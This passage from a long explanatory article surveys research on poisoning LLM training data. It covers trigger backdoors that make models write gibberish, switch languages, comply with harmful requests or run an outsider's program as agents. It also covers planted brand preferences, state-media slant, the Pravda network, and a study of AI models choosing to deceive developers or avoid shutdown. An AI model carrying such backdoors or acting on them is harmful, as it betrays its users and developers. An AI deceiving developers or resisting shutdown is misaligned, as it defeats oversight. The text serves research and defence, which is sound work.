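| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% | 83,000 |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% | 155,000 |

Earlier pretraining experiments fixed the share of planted text in the training data, often at 0.1%. If an attack needed that share, the attacker would have to get nearly nine million of these documents into a corpus the size of FineWeb. Measuring planted text as a share therefore makes large models look hard to poison.

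### Seventy-two models and a gibberish trigger

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested that conclusion in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* by training 72 models from scratch, in four sizes from 600 million to 13 billion parameters. They also trained the two smallest sizes on half and twice the usual amount of text, so the corpora ranged from 6 billion to 260 billion tokens. They planted 100, 250 or 500 documents at random positions in each corpus and trained every combination three times to see how much the results varied by chance.

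The planted documents taught the model a backdoor, which was to write gibberish after a certain trigger phrase. The researchers chose gibberish because they could measure it during pretraining, whereas many other backdoors show up only after post-training. They had each model continue 300 passages with and without the trigger, and compared the *perplexity* of the continuations. Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss per token, so a perplexity of 200 means that the tokens were about as hard to predict as a fair draw from 200 options. If the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50, the text was noticeably broken.

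No model reliably learned the backdoor from 100 planted documents, but models of all four sizes did from 250. With 250, the trigger raised perplexity by more than 200 by the end of training. Those 250 documents make up about one token in 620,000 in the largest corpus. The 13-billion-parameter model was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest one, but the extra text did not protect it from the backdoor.

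The smallest model was the least affected. In charts published by Anthropic, the AI company that ran the study with the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, 250 documents raised perplexity by about 240 in the 600-million-parameter model and by roughly 400 to 520 in the larger ones. With 500 documents, all four sizes ended between about 355 and 460, so 250 was probably close to the minimum needed to affect the smallest model. Souly and colleagues point out that larger models learn from fewer examples, which may make up for the extra clean text they are trained on.

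To check that the result wasn't specific to gibberish, the researchers planted a different backdoor, which switches the model from English to German. They used Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters whose developers had published copies saved at many points in its training. They resumed training from the halfway point, with planted samples making up between 0.1% and 5% of the new data. Models that had seen the same number of planted samples switched language about equally often, whatever the percentage.

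The amount of clean text Pythia had been trained on beforehand made little difference either. Copies saved after 35,000, 71,000 and 142,000 batches all learned the switch from four batches of planted text, or about 4,100 samples. That is many more than 250, though each sample also has less effect when samples are packed this tightly. The number needed seems roughly constant across corpus sizes, but there is no reason to expect the same number for every behaviour.

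Post-training data followed much the same pattern. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, on datasets with planted samples that taught it to comply with harmful requests when a trigger appeared. They then fitted a formula for the success rate with *b* planted samples in a dataset of *n* examples:

0.86 × *n*^(−0.86^*b*)

Setting this to 80% gives *b* ≈ 30 for a dataset of 1,000 examples and *b* ≈ 34 for 100,000. The number of planted examples rises by only about four, while their share of the dataset falls from 3% to 0.034%. The researchers caution that other formulas could fit the same results.

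An attacker might need more than 250 reader comments, because comments are much shorter than the documents planted in the gibberish experiment. Those documents averaged 1,680 tokens, while the test comments that Graf and colleagues ran through the Dolma 3 pipeline had about 37 words, or roughly 50 tokens. If the total number of tokens matters rather than the number of documents, an attacker would need about 8,400 such comments to match 250 documents. At an inclusion probability of 0.13%, the attacker would have to try about 6.5 million random pages instead of 190,000. Souly and colleagues varied the number of documents but not their typical length, so their experiment can't show which figure is closer to the truth.

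### What further clean training did

Souly and colleagues didn't post-train the gibberish models, so they don't know whether that backdoor would have survived in a finished assistant. They did test whether the German-switch backdoor survived more training on clean text. Once it worked almost every time, they trained Pythia on clean text alone for at least 1,700 more steps, and its success rate fell slowly. The rate of decline depended on how the planted samples had been spread through the earlier batches, but with only three cases, the researchers found no pattern they trusted.

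Training directly against the behaviour worked much faster. Fine-tuning the poisoned Pythia on 2,000 German questions with English answers cut the success rate almost to zero. In OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo, where the researchers had planted the switch during fine-tuning, 100 such examples brought the rate below 30%.

But these examples taught the model to do the opposite of the planted behaviour. A developer who doesn't know that a backdoor exists can't choose examples that target it so well. Ordinary safety training happens to oppose some likely backdoors, such as compliance with harmful requests, but few developers would think to write examples against a sudden switch to German.

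### Planting a preference instead of a trigger

Attackers may also want to change what a model tells everybody, without using a trigger. Graf and colleagues planted brand preferences in models of five sizes, from 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters. The planted texts favoured Citroen over Renault, Boeing over Airbus or Pfizer over Moderna. Each model was trained on about 40 tokens per parameter from Dolma 3's web pages.

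For each pair of names, the researchers wrote 60 short question-and-answer texts. They mixed 40 into the training data, at 0.001%, 0.01% or 0.1% of all tokens, and kept 20 for testing. The test measures how often a model gives a higher probability to an answer that favours the planted name than to the same answer with the names swapped. A model with no bias towards either name would score about 50%. The researchers then fine-tuned every model on clean chat and safety examples and tested it again. The table shows the change in score, in percentage points, compared with a clean model of the same size.

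| Model size | Base, 0.001% | Base, 0.01% | Base, 0.1% | Fine-tuned, 0.001% | Fine-tuned, 0.01% | Fine-tuned, 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million | +3.0 | +9.5 | +18.6 | +1.8 | +5.5 | +7.4 |
| 150 million | +4.7 | +16.0 | +20.1 | +3.1 | +5.3 | +5.6 |
| 260 million | +6.5 | +15.1 | +19.6 | +4.2 | +2.9 | +4.9 |
| 709 million | +11.1 | +17.6 | +20.7 | +1.5 | +2.7 | +0.9 |
| 1.3 billion | +11.2 | +18.7 | +19.0 | +2.3 | +3.3 | +2.6 |

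In the largest model, the highest rate raised the score by 19.0 points, from 52.5% to 71.5%. A hundredth of that rate still raised it by 11.2 points. After fine-tuning, only 2.6 and 2.3 points of these increases remained, respectively. The clean models' scores ranged from 51.3% to 56.5%, so some of the remaining increase may be due to chance. Fine-tuning removed a larger share of the preference from larger models. At the highest rate, 40% of the shift remained in the smallest model and 14% in the largest.

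Graf and colleagues set the amount of planted text as a share of the training data, but in their base models the size of the shift follows the number of planted tokens more closely. A 0.01% share is 260,000 tokens for the 65-million-parameter model, and a 0.001% share is 284,000 tokens for the 709-million-parameter model. The shifts are similar, at 9.5 and 11.1 points, although the shares differ by a factor of ten. With ten times as much planted text, the shifts are 18.6 and 17.6 points.

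The match isn't always so good. The 150-million-parameter model shifted by 16.0 points with 600,000 planted tokens, while the largest model shifted by only 11.2 points with 520,000. The experiment also wasn't designed to separate the two measures, because model size and corpus size grew together.

The answer would matter a lot at full scale. In FineWeb, 0.001% is 150 million tokens, or about three million short comments, while the 520,000 tokens that shifted the largest model are about 10,000 comments.

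### Why a trigger and a belief may follow different rules

As the poinsettia example showed, training pushes a model towards the proportions in its corpus. A backdoor depends on the proportion of planted pages among those that contain its trigger. If the trigger is rare enough, all of those pages are planted, however large the corpus is, so no clean text counteracts them. Pages planted to change a belief are diluted by every honest page on the same subject, and a larger corpus has more of those.

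Suppose an attacker plants 250 pages falsely claiming that spider plants kill cats, and the crawl contains one accurate page on the question for every 100 million tokens.

| Corpus | Honest pages on the question | Planted share of pages on the question | Planted share of pages with a rare trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 billion tokens | 120 | 68% | 100% |
| 260 billion tokens | 2,600 | 9% | 100% |
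| 15 trillion tokens | 150,000 | 0.2% | 100% |

On this account, the number of planted documents would decide whether a trigger works, and their share of the pages on a subject would decide whether a belief takes hold. But training only pushes the model toward these proportions, and it may not reach them. In the experiment with 100 planted documents, no other pages contained the trigger, yet the models didn't learn the backdoor. Souly and colleagues suspect that a model needs some minimum number of successive training steps on planted text.

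This explanation still needs testing. The base-model results of Graf and colleagues seem to count against it, since their planted preferences followed the number of tokens fairly well. But their clean models scored close to 50%, so the planted text had hardly any existing preference to overcome. Probably few web pages compare Citroen with Renault directly, so a preference between them may face almost as little competition as a trigger does.

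A better test would plant the same number of false claims in corpora of several sizes. Half the claims would be about a subject with many genuine pages, and half about an invented product. If the explanation is right, only the claims about the well-covered subject should have less effect on the model as the corpus grows.

Some planted text has no particular target and simply makes a model worse, which is what some users of Poison Fountain hope for. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, trained models with different shares of corrupted tokens and measured how much worse they became at predicting clean text. The relative increase in perplexity, Δ, roughly followed

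Δ ≈ *C* × *ε*^*a*

where *ε* is the corrupted share and *C* and *a* are constants fitted to the results. A simple argument predicts that *a* is 2. Corrupted text moves the model's parameters by a distance proportional to *ε*, and near the bottom of a smooth valley the loss rises with the square of the distance. A tenth of the corrupted text would then do a hundredth of the harm.

Halder and colleagues measured exponents that weren't whole numbers, and they prove that a smooth loss of this kind can't generally produce such exponents. They suspect that rare but informative examples are responsible. In a simplified model with many such examples, *a* can fall below 1. A tenth of the corrupted text then does more than a tenth of the harm, so small shares would be more damaging than the simple argument suggests. The researchers used larger shares than the backdoor experiments did. They also compared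 models trained on equal numbers of tokens, so the number of corrupted tokens might have predicted the damage just as well.

### What survives post-training

In *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024) were the first to track the effects of planted text from pretraining through to a finished chatbot. They trained models of about 600 million to 7 billion parameters on data that was 0.1% planted text, then fine-tuned them on clean conversations and applied *direct preference optimisation* (DPO), which trains a model to favour the better of two answers. Every model was trained on 100 billion tokens, so the planted text was always 100 million tokens, and the experiment can't separate the effect of the number of planted tokens from the effect of their share of the data.

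Three of the four planted behaviours survived. When the prompt contained the trigger, some models answered every request with gibberish. Others repeated their prompt when triggered, which could expose confidential instructions, and this attack worked better on larger models. The third behaviour needed no trigger, and made models favour certain products and state certain falsehoods when asked to compare two things. One 7-billion-parameter model wrote that Texas was smaller than California.

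The fourth behaviour, complying with harmful requests when the trigger appeared, did not measurably survive. The trigger still changed the model's answers, often into incoherent text, but a safety classifier detected no consistent increase in harmful answers. Zhang, Rando and colleagues suggest that their models may have been too weak to learn such a complicated behaviour, so a more capable model might be less safe.

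When the planted share was lowered in steps, the gibberish backdoor still clearly survived at 0.001%, or one million tokens. This agrees with Souly and colleagues, who later found that 100 documents, or about 168,000 tokens, were too few and that 420,000 tokens were enough. The experiments used different corpora and different planted text, but both suggest that a gibberish backdoor takes between a hundred thousand and a million tokens.

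The results for preferences are harder to reconcile. Zhang, Rando and colleagues found that planted preferences survived both fine-tuning and DPO, while Graf and colleagues found that fine-tuning alone removed most of the effect in their two largest models. The two teams used different clean data for post-training, and neither tried the other's recipe. A developer can't assume that post-training will remove the effects of planted text that the filters missed.

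### A more dangerous behaviour

A backdoor in an *agent*, a model that acts on a computer by itself, could do more damage than one that produces gibberish. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) planted text in pretraining data to make an agent download and run an outsider's program whenever a trigger appeared. They trained models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens from FineWeb, then turned them into agents with clean fine-tuning, DPO and reinforcement learning on computer tasks.

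Each agent made 32 attempts at every prompt, and the attack succeeded on a prompt if the agent issued the harmful command at least once. The table shows the results at a planted share of 0.1%.

| Model size | Prompts with one type of trigger | Prompts with another type |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 2.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 4.0% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 10.5% |

Allowing 32 attempts makes the rates look high. If every prompt were equally vulnerable and the chance of success in one attempt were *p*, the chance of at least one success would be

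1 − (1 − *p*)³²

A result of 92.7% then corresponds to about 8% per attempt, and 10.5% to about 0.35%. The true averages could be higher, because some prompts are more vulnerable than others. Hu and colleagues argue that using 32 attempts is justified because a deployed agent encounters a trigger many times and an attacker needs only one success.

Without a trigger, the poisoned agents issued the command in at most 0.06% of attempts. They also did about as well as clean models on ordinary tests. After pretraining, the poisoned 4-billion-parameter models averaged 58.5%, and the clean one averaged 58.3%. A developer who looked only at these scores would have no reason to suspect poisoning.

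The high success rates required a lot of planted text. A share of 0.1% was 100 million tokens, or about 500,000 documents. Given how likely a reader comment is to end up in the training data, an attacker would have to try posting on more than 380 million random pages to get that many documents included.

Hu and colleagues also tried much smaller amounts with the less effective type of trigger. With 2,500 documents, or 0.0005% of the corpus, the 4-billion-parameter agent issued the command on 1.4% of prompts. With 20 times as many documents, it did so on only 0.8%. They trained one model with each amount and attributed the drop to chance. The agent never issued the command on the same tasks without the trigger, so the planted documents probably had a weak effect.

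In this experiment the backdoor was stronger in larger models. Hu and colleagues suspect that larger models are better at retaining a rare association through post-training. Graf and colleagues, however, found that preferences faded more in their larger models. One possible reason is that clean chat data contains many ordinary comparisons and opinions that could compete with planted beliefs or preferences, but nothing that resembles the trigger. The two experiments also differ in model size, post-training and what they measured, which may also explain the opposite results.

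### Checking the answer or the action

False medical claims are a worry because a patient or doctor may act on them. In *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*, Alber, Yang and colleagues (2025) simulated an attack by inserting medical misinformation into a popular training dataset. They found that even a small amount could produce a harmful model.

Alber and colleagues' defence is an algorithm that checks a model's answers, so nobody has to find the planted pages. It compares the answers with a *knowledge graph*, a database of fixed relationships such as which drug treats which disease. An answer that contradicts the graph, or asserts a relationship missing from it, could go to a person for review. The check should work equally well whether an error came from an attacker or an honest mistake on a web page. But it can only be as good as the graph, and a new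 treatment that nobody has added yet would look like misinformation. Most subjects people ask chatbots about have no such database.

Hu and colleagues recommend checking an agent's commands before they run. A developer can confine the agent to an isolated part of the computer, allow only certain commands or ask a person to approve risky ones. These measures don't require knowing the trigger, but they make the agent slower or less useful. Hu and colleagues didn't measure how well these measures would have worked against the backdoors.

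### From small models to deployed ones

The well-known finding about 250 documents rests on narrow evidence. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) objects that making a model produce gibberish is much simpler than making it steal data, and that the largest model tested was far smaller than the leading commercial ones. Anthropic also described the planted behaviour as low-stakes and left open whether the pattern would hold for larger models or more harmful behaviours.

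Hu and colleagues partly answer the objection about low stakes, because running an outsider's program is among the most harmful things a backdoor can make a model do. But they got high success rates only with hundreds of thousands of documents, and they didn't vary the size of the corpus. So their experiment doesn't show that a small, constant number of documents would be enough for a behaviour like this.

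The objection about size still stands, because the largest model in any of these backdoor experiments had 13 billion parameters and read 260 billion tokens, less than 2% as many as FineWeb contains. If 250 documents were also enough to backdoor a model trained on all of FineWeb, they would make up about one token in 36 million, nearly 60 times more dilute than in the largest corpus Souly and colleagues used. None of these papers demonstrates a pretraining backdoor in a deployed frontier model.

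Zhang, Rando and colleagues propose that developers of such models deliberately plant harmless backdoors in large training runs, at several known rates, and check which ones remain after post-training. Each backdoor would need its own trigger, and the developer would have to keep the triggers secret so that nobody could activate the backdoors in the finished product. Developers could test several amounts of planted text at full scale in a single run, at almost no extra training cost.

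## Finding and correcting a slant that many pages share

Attackers plant some text to change models, but much more text slants them by accident. Governments, companies and novelists write it for people, and developers later train on it. This text easily passes the usual filters because it is fluent and often professionally edited. Developers can see the slant only by comparing many pages or by comparing models trained on different pages.

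The best-studied example is news that governments control. *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, *Nature*, May 2026) traces such news from web pages to chatbots' answers in six connected studies. It focuses on China, where the Publicity Department scripts some of the news, so researchers can follow the scripted wording from site to site.

### State media in the corpus

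The researchers began with CulturaX, an open multilingual corpus derived from Common Crawl. They compared five-word sequences in its Chinese documents with two collections of state text, one of scripted news articles and one from Xuexi Qiangguo, the Communist Party's study app. More than 3.1 million documents matched, or 1.64% of the Chinese part, about 41 times the share from Chinese Wikipedia. Among documents that mention political leaders or institutions, the match rate was as high as 24%, so the average greatly understates the influence of state text on the subjects governments care about most.

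Commercial developers don't publish their training data, so Waight and colleagues looked for traces of state text in the models themselves. They gave commercial models the first half of distinctive state-media phrases and counted how often the models completed them. According to the study's companion site, the models did so 3% to 10% of the time, at least as often as they completed phrases from general web text. The models had almost certainly seen these phrases in training, though the test can't measure how much state text was in their training data.

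Much of the state text probably came from sites with no formal connection to the state. In Princeton SPIA's *The Impact of Government-Controlled Media on LLMs* (2026), Brandon Stewart, one of the researchers, describes how the same wording moves through newspapers, apps, reposts and ordinary web pages. In *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries*, Li, Haider and colleagues (2026) searched FineWeb and its multilingual successor only for pages on state outlets' own websites, and found these made up 0.2% of the Chinese pages. The figure from CulturaX is eight times as high. The two teams used different corpora and definitions of state text, but copies on other sites could explain much of the gap.

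### From the corpus to the answers

Only one of the six studies changed a model's training data, so only that study can show directly that state media causes a slant. Waight and colleagues took Llama-2-13b, an open model from Meta, and continued its pretraining on different sets of Chinese documents. When prompted in Chinese, the model trained on as few as 6,400 documents of state-coordinated media gave a more pro-government answer than the original in nearly 80% of comparisons. Scripted news had a larger effect than other state media, which had a larger effect than general Chinese web text, so training on more Chinese text can't be the only cause.

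The slant also spread to answers in other languages, especially languages with similar writing systems, which share tokens with Chinese. But the researchers added the documents in concentrated form after the original pretraining. In a normal training run, the same 6,400 documents would be scattered among billions of others and would probably have less effect.

Two further studies audited commercial models by asking the same political questions in Chinese and in English. Nine people compared pairs of answers from OpenAI's GPT-3.5 without knowing which language each prompt was in. For questions about China, they rated the answer to the Chinese prompt as more favourable to the government in 75.3% of comparisons. For other questions the result was no different from chance, so the model wasn't simply more agreeable in Chinese. Questions that real users had asked produced the same pattern. These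 audits show that the language of a question changes the answer, but not that state media is the reason, because the researchers didn't control the models' training data. Chinese web text might favour the government partly because private writers censor themselves.

The last study covered 37 countries where a single language is largely confined to the country. *Language Models Trained on State Media Sources Launder Propaganda* (Hendrix, 2026) gives the threshold as 70% of the language's speakers living there. The researchers compared models' answers in each language with their answers in English, then compared the difference with the country's score on the World Press Freedom Index. The less free the press, the more the local-language answers favoured the government. In countries with the freest press, the answers differed little, and the local-language ones were sometimes slightly more critical.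 Waight and colleagues call this result correlational. Countries without a free press differ from others in many ways, any of which could affect what people write online.

The original audits date from 2023 and 2024. Solomon Messing, a co-author, repeated the core studies on current models and found that the results mostly held. Across 38 countries, lower press freedom went with more pro-government answers (a correlation of −0.89), though this doesn't show that one causes the other. Every current model he tested still favoured China's leaders and institutions more in Chinese than in English, and the newer models completed far more of the state-media phrases. Because Messing worked on the original audits, his check doesn't replace an independent replication.

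Training data alone doesn't explain some results. *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) tested models on Taiwan's sovereignty and reported that the model from DeepSeek, a Chinese company, was more biased towards Beijing in English than in Chinese. If Chinese-language text were the cause, the bias should have been at least as strong in Chinese. The paper suggests that the company may have tuned the model for foreign readers, but calls this speculative.

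Chinese regulations also require companies to restrict politically sensitive content, as *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* describes. *Large language models reflect the ideology of their creators* points out that a developer's home region affects its choice of training data, the languages it supports and its moderation rules, and that outsiders can hardly separate these influences. The Llama experiment shows that state media can slant a model, but how much of a commercial model's slant comes from its training data remains unknown.

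### Why small languages are more exposed

Li and colleagues measured the amount of state media in each language. They used State Media Monitor, a database that rates outlets by their funding, ownership and editorial control, and found 118 million pages in 114 languages. Their definition of state media includes public broadcasters with independent editors, such as the BBC. The last column of the table is the product of the two before it, and gives the share of all pages in the language that comes from outlets under state editorial control.

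| Language | Pages from state media | Share of those from controlled outlets | Controlled outlets' share of all pages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uyghur | 17.8% | 58.5% | 10.4% |
| Belarusian | 7.8% | 59.9% | 4.7% |
| Serbian (Latin script) | 7.0% | 95.5% | 6.7% |
| Hausa | 7.0% | 2.7% | 0.2% |
| Khmer | 6.8% | 85.1% | 5.8% |
| Māori | 6.8% | 0% | 0% |
| Arabic | 5.3% | 83.3% | 4.4% |

State media of both kinds makes up only 1.0% of Russian-language pages. Russian outlets publish an enormous amount, but so do other people writing in Russian.

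If a state's outlets supply *s* pages in a language and everyone else supplies *o*, the state's share is

*s*/(*s* + *o*)

If a government newsroom has 100,000 pages in the crawl, it supplies 10% of the text in a language with 900,000 other pages, but only 0.01% in a language with a billion others. A government can pay for a newsroom in any language, while the amount of other writing depends on how many people speak the language, whether they have internet access and whether they can publish safely. If developers repeat documents in small languages to make up for their scarcity, the state's share stays the same because they repeat its articles too.

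Text in larger languages could dilute the slant if models combined what they learn from all languages. The audits suggest that models do this only in part, since their answers vary with the language of the question. A question asked in Belarusian may therefore get a more slanted answer than the same question asked in English.

Scottish Gaelic gets 6.4% of its pages from state media, but none of them come from controlled outlets, so a high share in the table isn't always a sign of propaganda. In a small language, a few outlets have great influence on a model, and their effect depends on who runs them.

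State media never made up much more than 0.6% of English pages in any crawl, but controlled outlets' share of those pages rose from 39% in 2013 to 93% in 2025. Li and colleagues attribute the last sharp rise to publishers blocking web crawlers. The number of crawled pages from independent outlets fell several-fold, while the number from controlled outlets changed far less. So a corpus can become more slanted even if governments publish no more than before.

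Coverage can be slanted even when each sentence is accurate. Li and colleagues' sample of English-language articles from controlled outlets included 215,984 from Russia and 4,066 from Ukraine. They grouped factual statements from both into 1,476 topics, more than 1,100 of which contained statements only from Russian outlets. A model trained on those articles would mostly learn what Russian editors had chosen to cover. On Crimea, which both sides covered, one Russian outlet wrote that the peninsula had "rejoined" Russia, while a Ukrainian outlet wrote that Russia had "annexed" it.

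### Does the Pravda network target training data?

Some researchers believe that Russian propagandists now deliberately write for AI models. Their main example is the Pravda network, a group of websites, unrelated to the newspaper of that name, that republish posts from Russian state media, official sites and pro-Kremlin Telegram channels. *Introducing our new Pravda network dataset* (Nelly P., 2026) reports more than 15 million articles on 88 sites in 47 languages. In July 2025, the European Union sanctioned TigerWeb, the company in occupied Crimea that a French government agency had linked to the network.

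The American Sunlight Project, a research group, called the tactic *LLM grooming*. Its researchers argued in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Russian networks flood the Internet with propaganda, aiming to corrupt AI chatbots* that the network was filling the web with propaganda, possibly to make chatbots repeat it. According to Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025), they had warned in February 2025 that the network seemed to aim at chatbots rather than human readers. In March 2025 NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, tested ten leading chatbots on false claims from the network and reported that the chatbots repeated the claims in 33% of answers.

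News reports often described this as corruption of training data, as in the headline of Meduza's *Russian disinformation network flooded training data to manipulate Western AI chatbots* (2025). But the NewsGuard statement quoted by Meduza refers to the chatbots' "retrieved data", which usually means pages that a chatbot finds while answering. A chatbot's citation of a page shows that its search tool found the page, but is no evidence that the page was in the training corpus.

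In *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025) gave 13 prompts about Kremlin-linked claims to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Grok from Manchester and Bern. Only 5% of the answers repeated disinformation and 8% referred to Kremlin-linked sites, according to a summary by the University of Technology Sydney (UTS, 2025). The researchers found little evidence of grooming and concluded that the references instead reflected *data voids*, which are subjects with so little reliable text that a search returns whatever there is.

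The choice of questions may explain much of the difference between 33% and 5%. NewsGuard asked about false claims that the network had spread, and few other pages may have covered some of them. Both samples were also small. A later test by the German broadcaster NDR came closer to the lower figure. Centrum.cz's *Miliony zpráv jako potrava pro chatboty. Jak kremelská propaganda infikuje AI* reports that chatbots in that test cited the network in 2 of 30 queries, although its German site had published more than 800,000 articles in three years.

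The evidence that Russian propagandists want to influence AI is stronger than the evidence that they have succeeded. Glavcom's *Росія намагалася навчити чат-ботів просувати свої наративи* summarises a Bloomberg report on 73 leaked documents from the Social Design Agency, a different Russian operator. The agency planned about 200,000 web pages for Germany, partly to "train" six AI platforms. An expert quoted in the report thought the agency meant to reach chatbots indirectly, by filling search results.

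Lawfare argues that data voids and deliberate grooming are both at work. The two explanations are compatible, since a propagandist trying to influence chatbots would do best on subjects that nobody else covers. To find out whether the network has affected training, researchers would have to ask models about its claims with search turned off, and compare models trained before and after the claims first appeared.

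A developer can block the network's 88 sites and lose almost nothing useful, because the sites publish nothing original. But this doesn't remove the sources they copy. Li and colleagues found 14.5 million pages from Russian-controlled outlets already in FineWeb and its successor, counting repeated copies from different crawls. Blocking the sites also doesn't fill a data void, so someone still has to write an accurate page about the false claim in the language people use to ask about it.

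### What models read about AI

Training data also includes a lot of text about AI, and much of it describes machines that deceive people or seize power. Novelists wrote some of it to entertain, and safety researchers wrote some to warn of real risks. *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) investigated whether this material makes a model more likely to behave badly when a prompt identifies it as an AI assistant.

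Researchers trained four versions of a model with 6.9 billion parameters. The first was trained on ordinary web text, and the second on the same text with most discussion of AI removed. The other two were trained on the complete web text plus about 1% synthetic documents, written by language models, in which AI systems face high-stakes decisions. The AI systems choose well in one version's documents and badly in the other's. Each version then answered questions that described a situation and offered a good action and a bad one. The bad action typically helped the AI avoid shutdown, gain resources or deceive its developers.

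The researchers had written synthetic documents about the situations in 2,671 of the questions. They held back another 1,503 questions, based on textbooks, to see whether the effect would carry over to new situations. The table shows how often each version chose the bad action.

| Training text | Questions with matching documents | Held-back questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
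| Discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Extra documents about bad behaviour | 51% | 40% |
| Extra documents about good behaviour | 9% | 6% |

The held-back questions are the better test, because the model had read stories that practically contained the answers to the others. Picking at random would score 50%, so the model trained on ordinary web text had only a slight preference for good behaviour. Extra stories about bad AI made little difference, while stories about good AI had a large effect.

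Tice and colleagues then gave all four versions the same fine-tuning and DPO. With a prompt that asked for helpful, harmless and honest behaviour, the ordinary version still chose the bad action 34% of the time, compared with 9% for the version with the good examples. This gap of 25 percentage points was down from 36. The version with extra bad examples behaved better than the ordinary one, which doesn't fit the simple idea that gloomy stories make assistants behave badly. The researchers suggest that a model that has seen more bad behaviour may be easier to correct. When they added the bad examples near the end of pretraining instead, some of the harm remained after post-training.

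Because training is expensive, the researchers trained each version only once and couldn't measure how much the scores vary by chance. They also left out the reinforcement learning that leading developers now use, and a choice between two described actions is a poor guide to what an agent would do. The good examples didn't protect against *emergent misalignment*, in which a model trained on one narrow kind of bad behaviour starts to behave badly in general.

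### Removing slanted text or outweighing it

The easiest remedy is a *domain blocklist*, which removes every page from listed websites. Tilde, a Latvian language-technology company, used one for TildeOpen, an open 30-billion-parameter model for 34 European languages. Tilde removed sites banned in the EU for spreading propaganda, relying in part on a list from Latvia's media regulator, but still found anti-Ukrainian and anti-Western propaganda in the remaining Russian text (Bergmanis, Kronis and colleagues, 2026, *TildeOpen LLM*).

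So they had a program sort the Russian documents into 200 clusters by vocabulary, then deleted the clusters whose keywords concerned geopolitics, history, war or LGBT people, about 5% of the Russian documents. But articles on opposite sides of a war use many of the same words, so an exiled Russian journalist's report could end up in the same cluster as the propaganda it refutes. Deleting these clusters therefore reduces both the propaganda and the other Russian writing on these subjects that a model can learn from.

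In *SWARM*, Tonneau, Dubey and colleagues (2026) tested how well blocklists and content classifiers find Russian propaganda. They searched in nine languages for 20 recurring pro-Kremlin narratives, such as the claim that sanctions against Russia mainly harm the EU. Human reviewers judged that 388 of the 2,183 search results, or 18%, supported the narrative being searched for.

A blocklist of known propaganda sites caught only 35% of the supportive documents, and only 43% of the documents it flagged were supportive. Of the 251 supportive documents it missed, 69% were on the sites of mainstream news outlets, governments, international organisations or fact-checkers. One was a commentary arguing that sanctions were hurting Europe more than Russia, published in the German newspaper *taz*, which no reasonable blocklist would include.

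Language models that read each document did better. The researchers scored the methods by F1, the harmonic mean of the share of supportive documents found and the share of flagged documents that are supportive. The blocklist scored 0.39, classifiers trained on the judges' labels scored about 0.5, and the best model, GPT-5.4, scored 0.73 on documents in their original language. Smaller models often flagged pages that discussed a narrative without endorsing it.

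Suppose a corpus contains 100 pages on a disputed question, and 24 of them support a government's line. The developer could keep all 100 and add *counterweight text*, which presents other views or accurate information. They would need to add 140 such pages to reduce the share supporting the government to 10%.

| Remedy | Supporting pages | Other pages | Supporting share |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24 | 76 | 24% |
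| Blocklist | 16 | 68 | 19% |
| GPT-5.4 as a classifier | 7 | 72 | 9% |
| 140 pages of counterweight text | 24 | 216 | 10% |

The blocklist hardly helps, because it removes as many other pages as pages that support the line. The classifier does well here, but its mistakes would matter more if the propaganda were rarer. If only 1,000 of 100,000 pages supported the line, the classifier would find about 690 of them and wrongly flag about 5,500 others, so nearly 90% of the deleted pages would be harmless.

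Adding text that counters a slant avoids the need to delete pages. In an experiment by Tice and colleagues, adding good examples worked much better than removing discussion of AI, even though the filter had flagged 9.3% of the pretraining data and the added documents made up only about 1%. Adding them only in the last tenth of base training took about a tenth as much synthetic text and had most of the effect. The models with added text scored 2 to 4 percentage points lower on average across seven tests of general ability.

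It is less clear that this would work for politics. Tice and colleagues knew which behaviour they wanted and could generate millions of examples of it. A developer who needs 140 more Uyghur pages on a disputed question may not find them, and would then have to translate pages from other languages or have a model write them. The new pages would bring in the translator's or the model's slant, and nobody would have checked them. Giving trusted sources more weight, which the next section covers, also requires that such sources exist in the language.

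Adding propaganda from the other side is no substitute for accurate text. Li and colleagues asked four models questions about disputed territories, supplying state media in the prompt rather than in training. When the prompt included outlets from all the countries that claimed a territory, a model's answers varied less across languages than when it included only one country's. But mixing the sources also led to the largest drops in agreement with Wikipedia.

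### Who decides what counts as slanted

Each of these remedies requires someone to decide which text is slanted, and reasonable people disagree about that. In the SWARM project, two trained judges read most documents and a third settled their disagreements. The first two judges' agreement was 0.54, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. They rarely disagreed about concrete claims. A third judge had to decide 5% of cases on whether the Ukrainian army has a Nazi ideology, compared with 25% on whether Russia's economy can prosper despite sanctions. The *taz* commentary may well be wrong about sanctions, but it is an ordinary opinion in a democratic debate, and a model trained without such opinions would also be slanted.

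Outlet ratings can also change suddenly. In 2025, State Media Monitor moved the US Agency for Global Media, which runs Voice of America and Radio Free Asia, from the independent category to the controlled one. Now 58% of the English pages from American state media, some nine million, count as controlled, up from none under the previous year's ratings. Many of those pages are years old and their text hasn't changed. A developer who filters out controlled outlets would now delete all nine million, though the same filter would have kept them a year earlier.

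The same tools can also help a government impose a slant. Tilde used topic clusters to remove Russian propaganda, and a Chinese company that has to restrict politically sensitive content could use them in much the same way to remove criticism of the government. Waight and colleagues want AI companies to be more open about their training data. For a filter, that would mean publishing the blocklist, the definition given to the judges and a sample of the deleted pages, so that people who disagree with the developer can check what the filter removed.

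## Correcting for the gap between the crawl and the use

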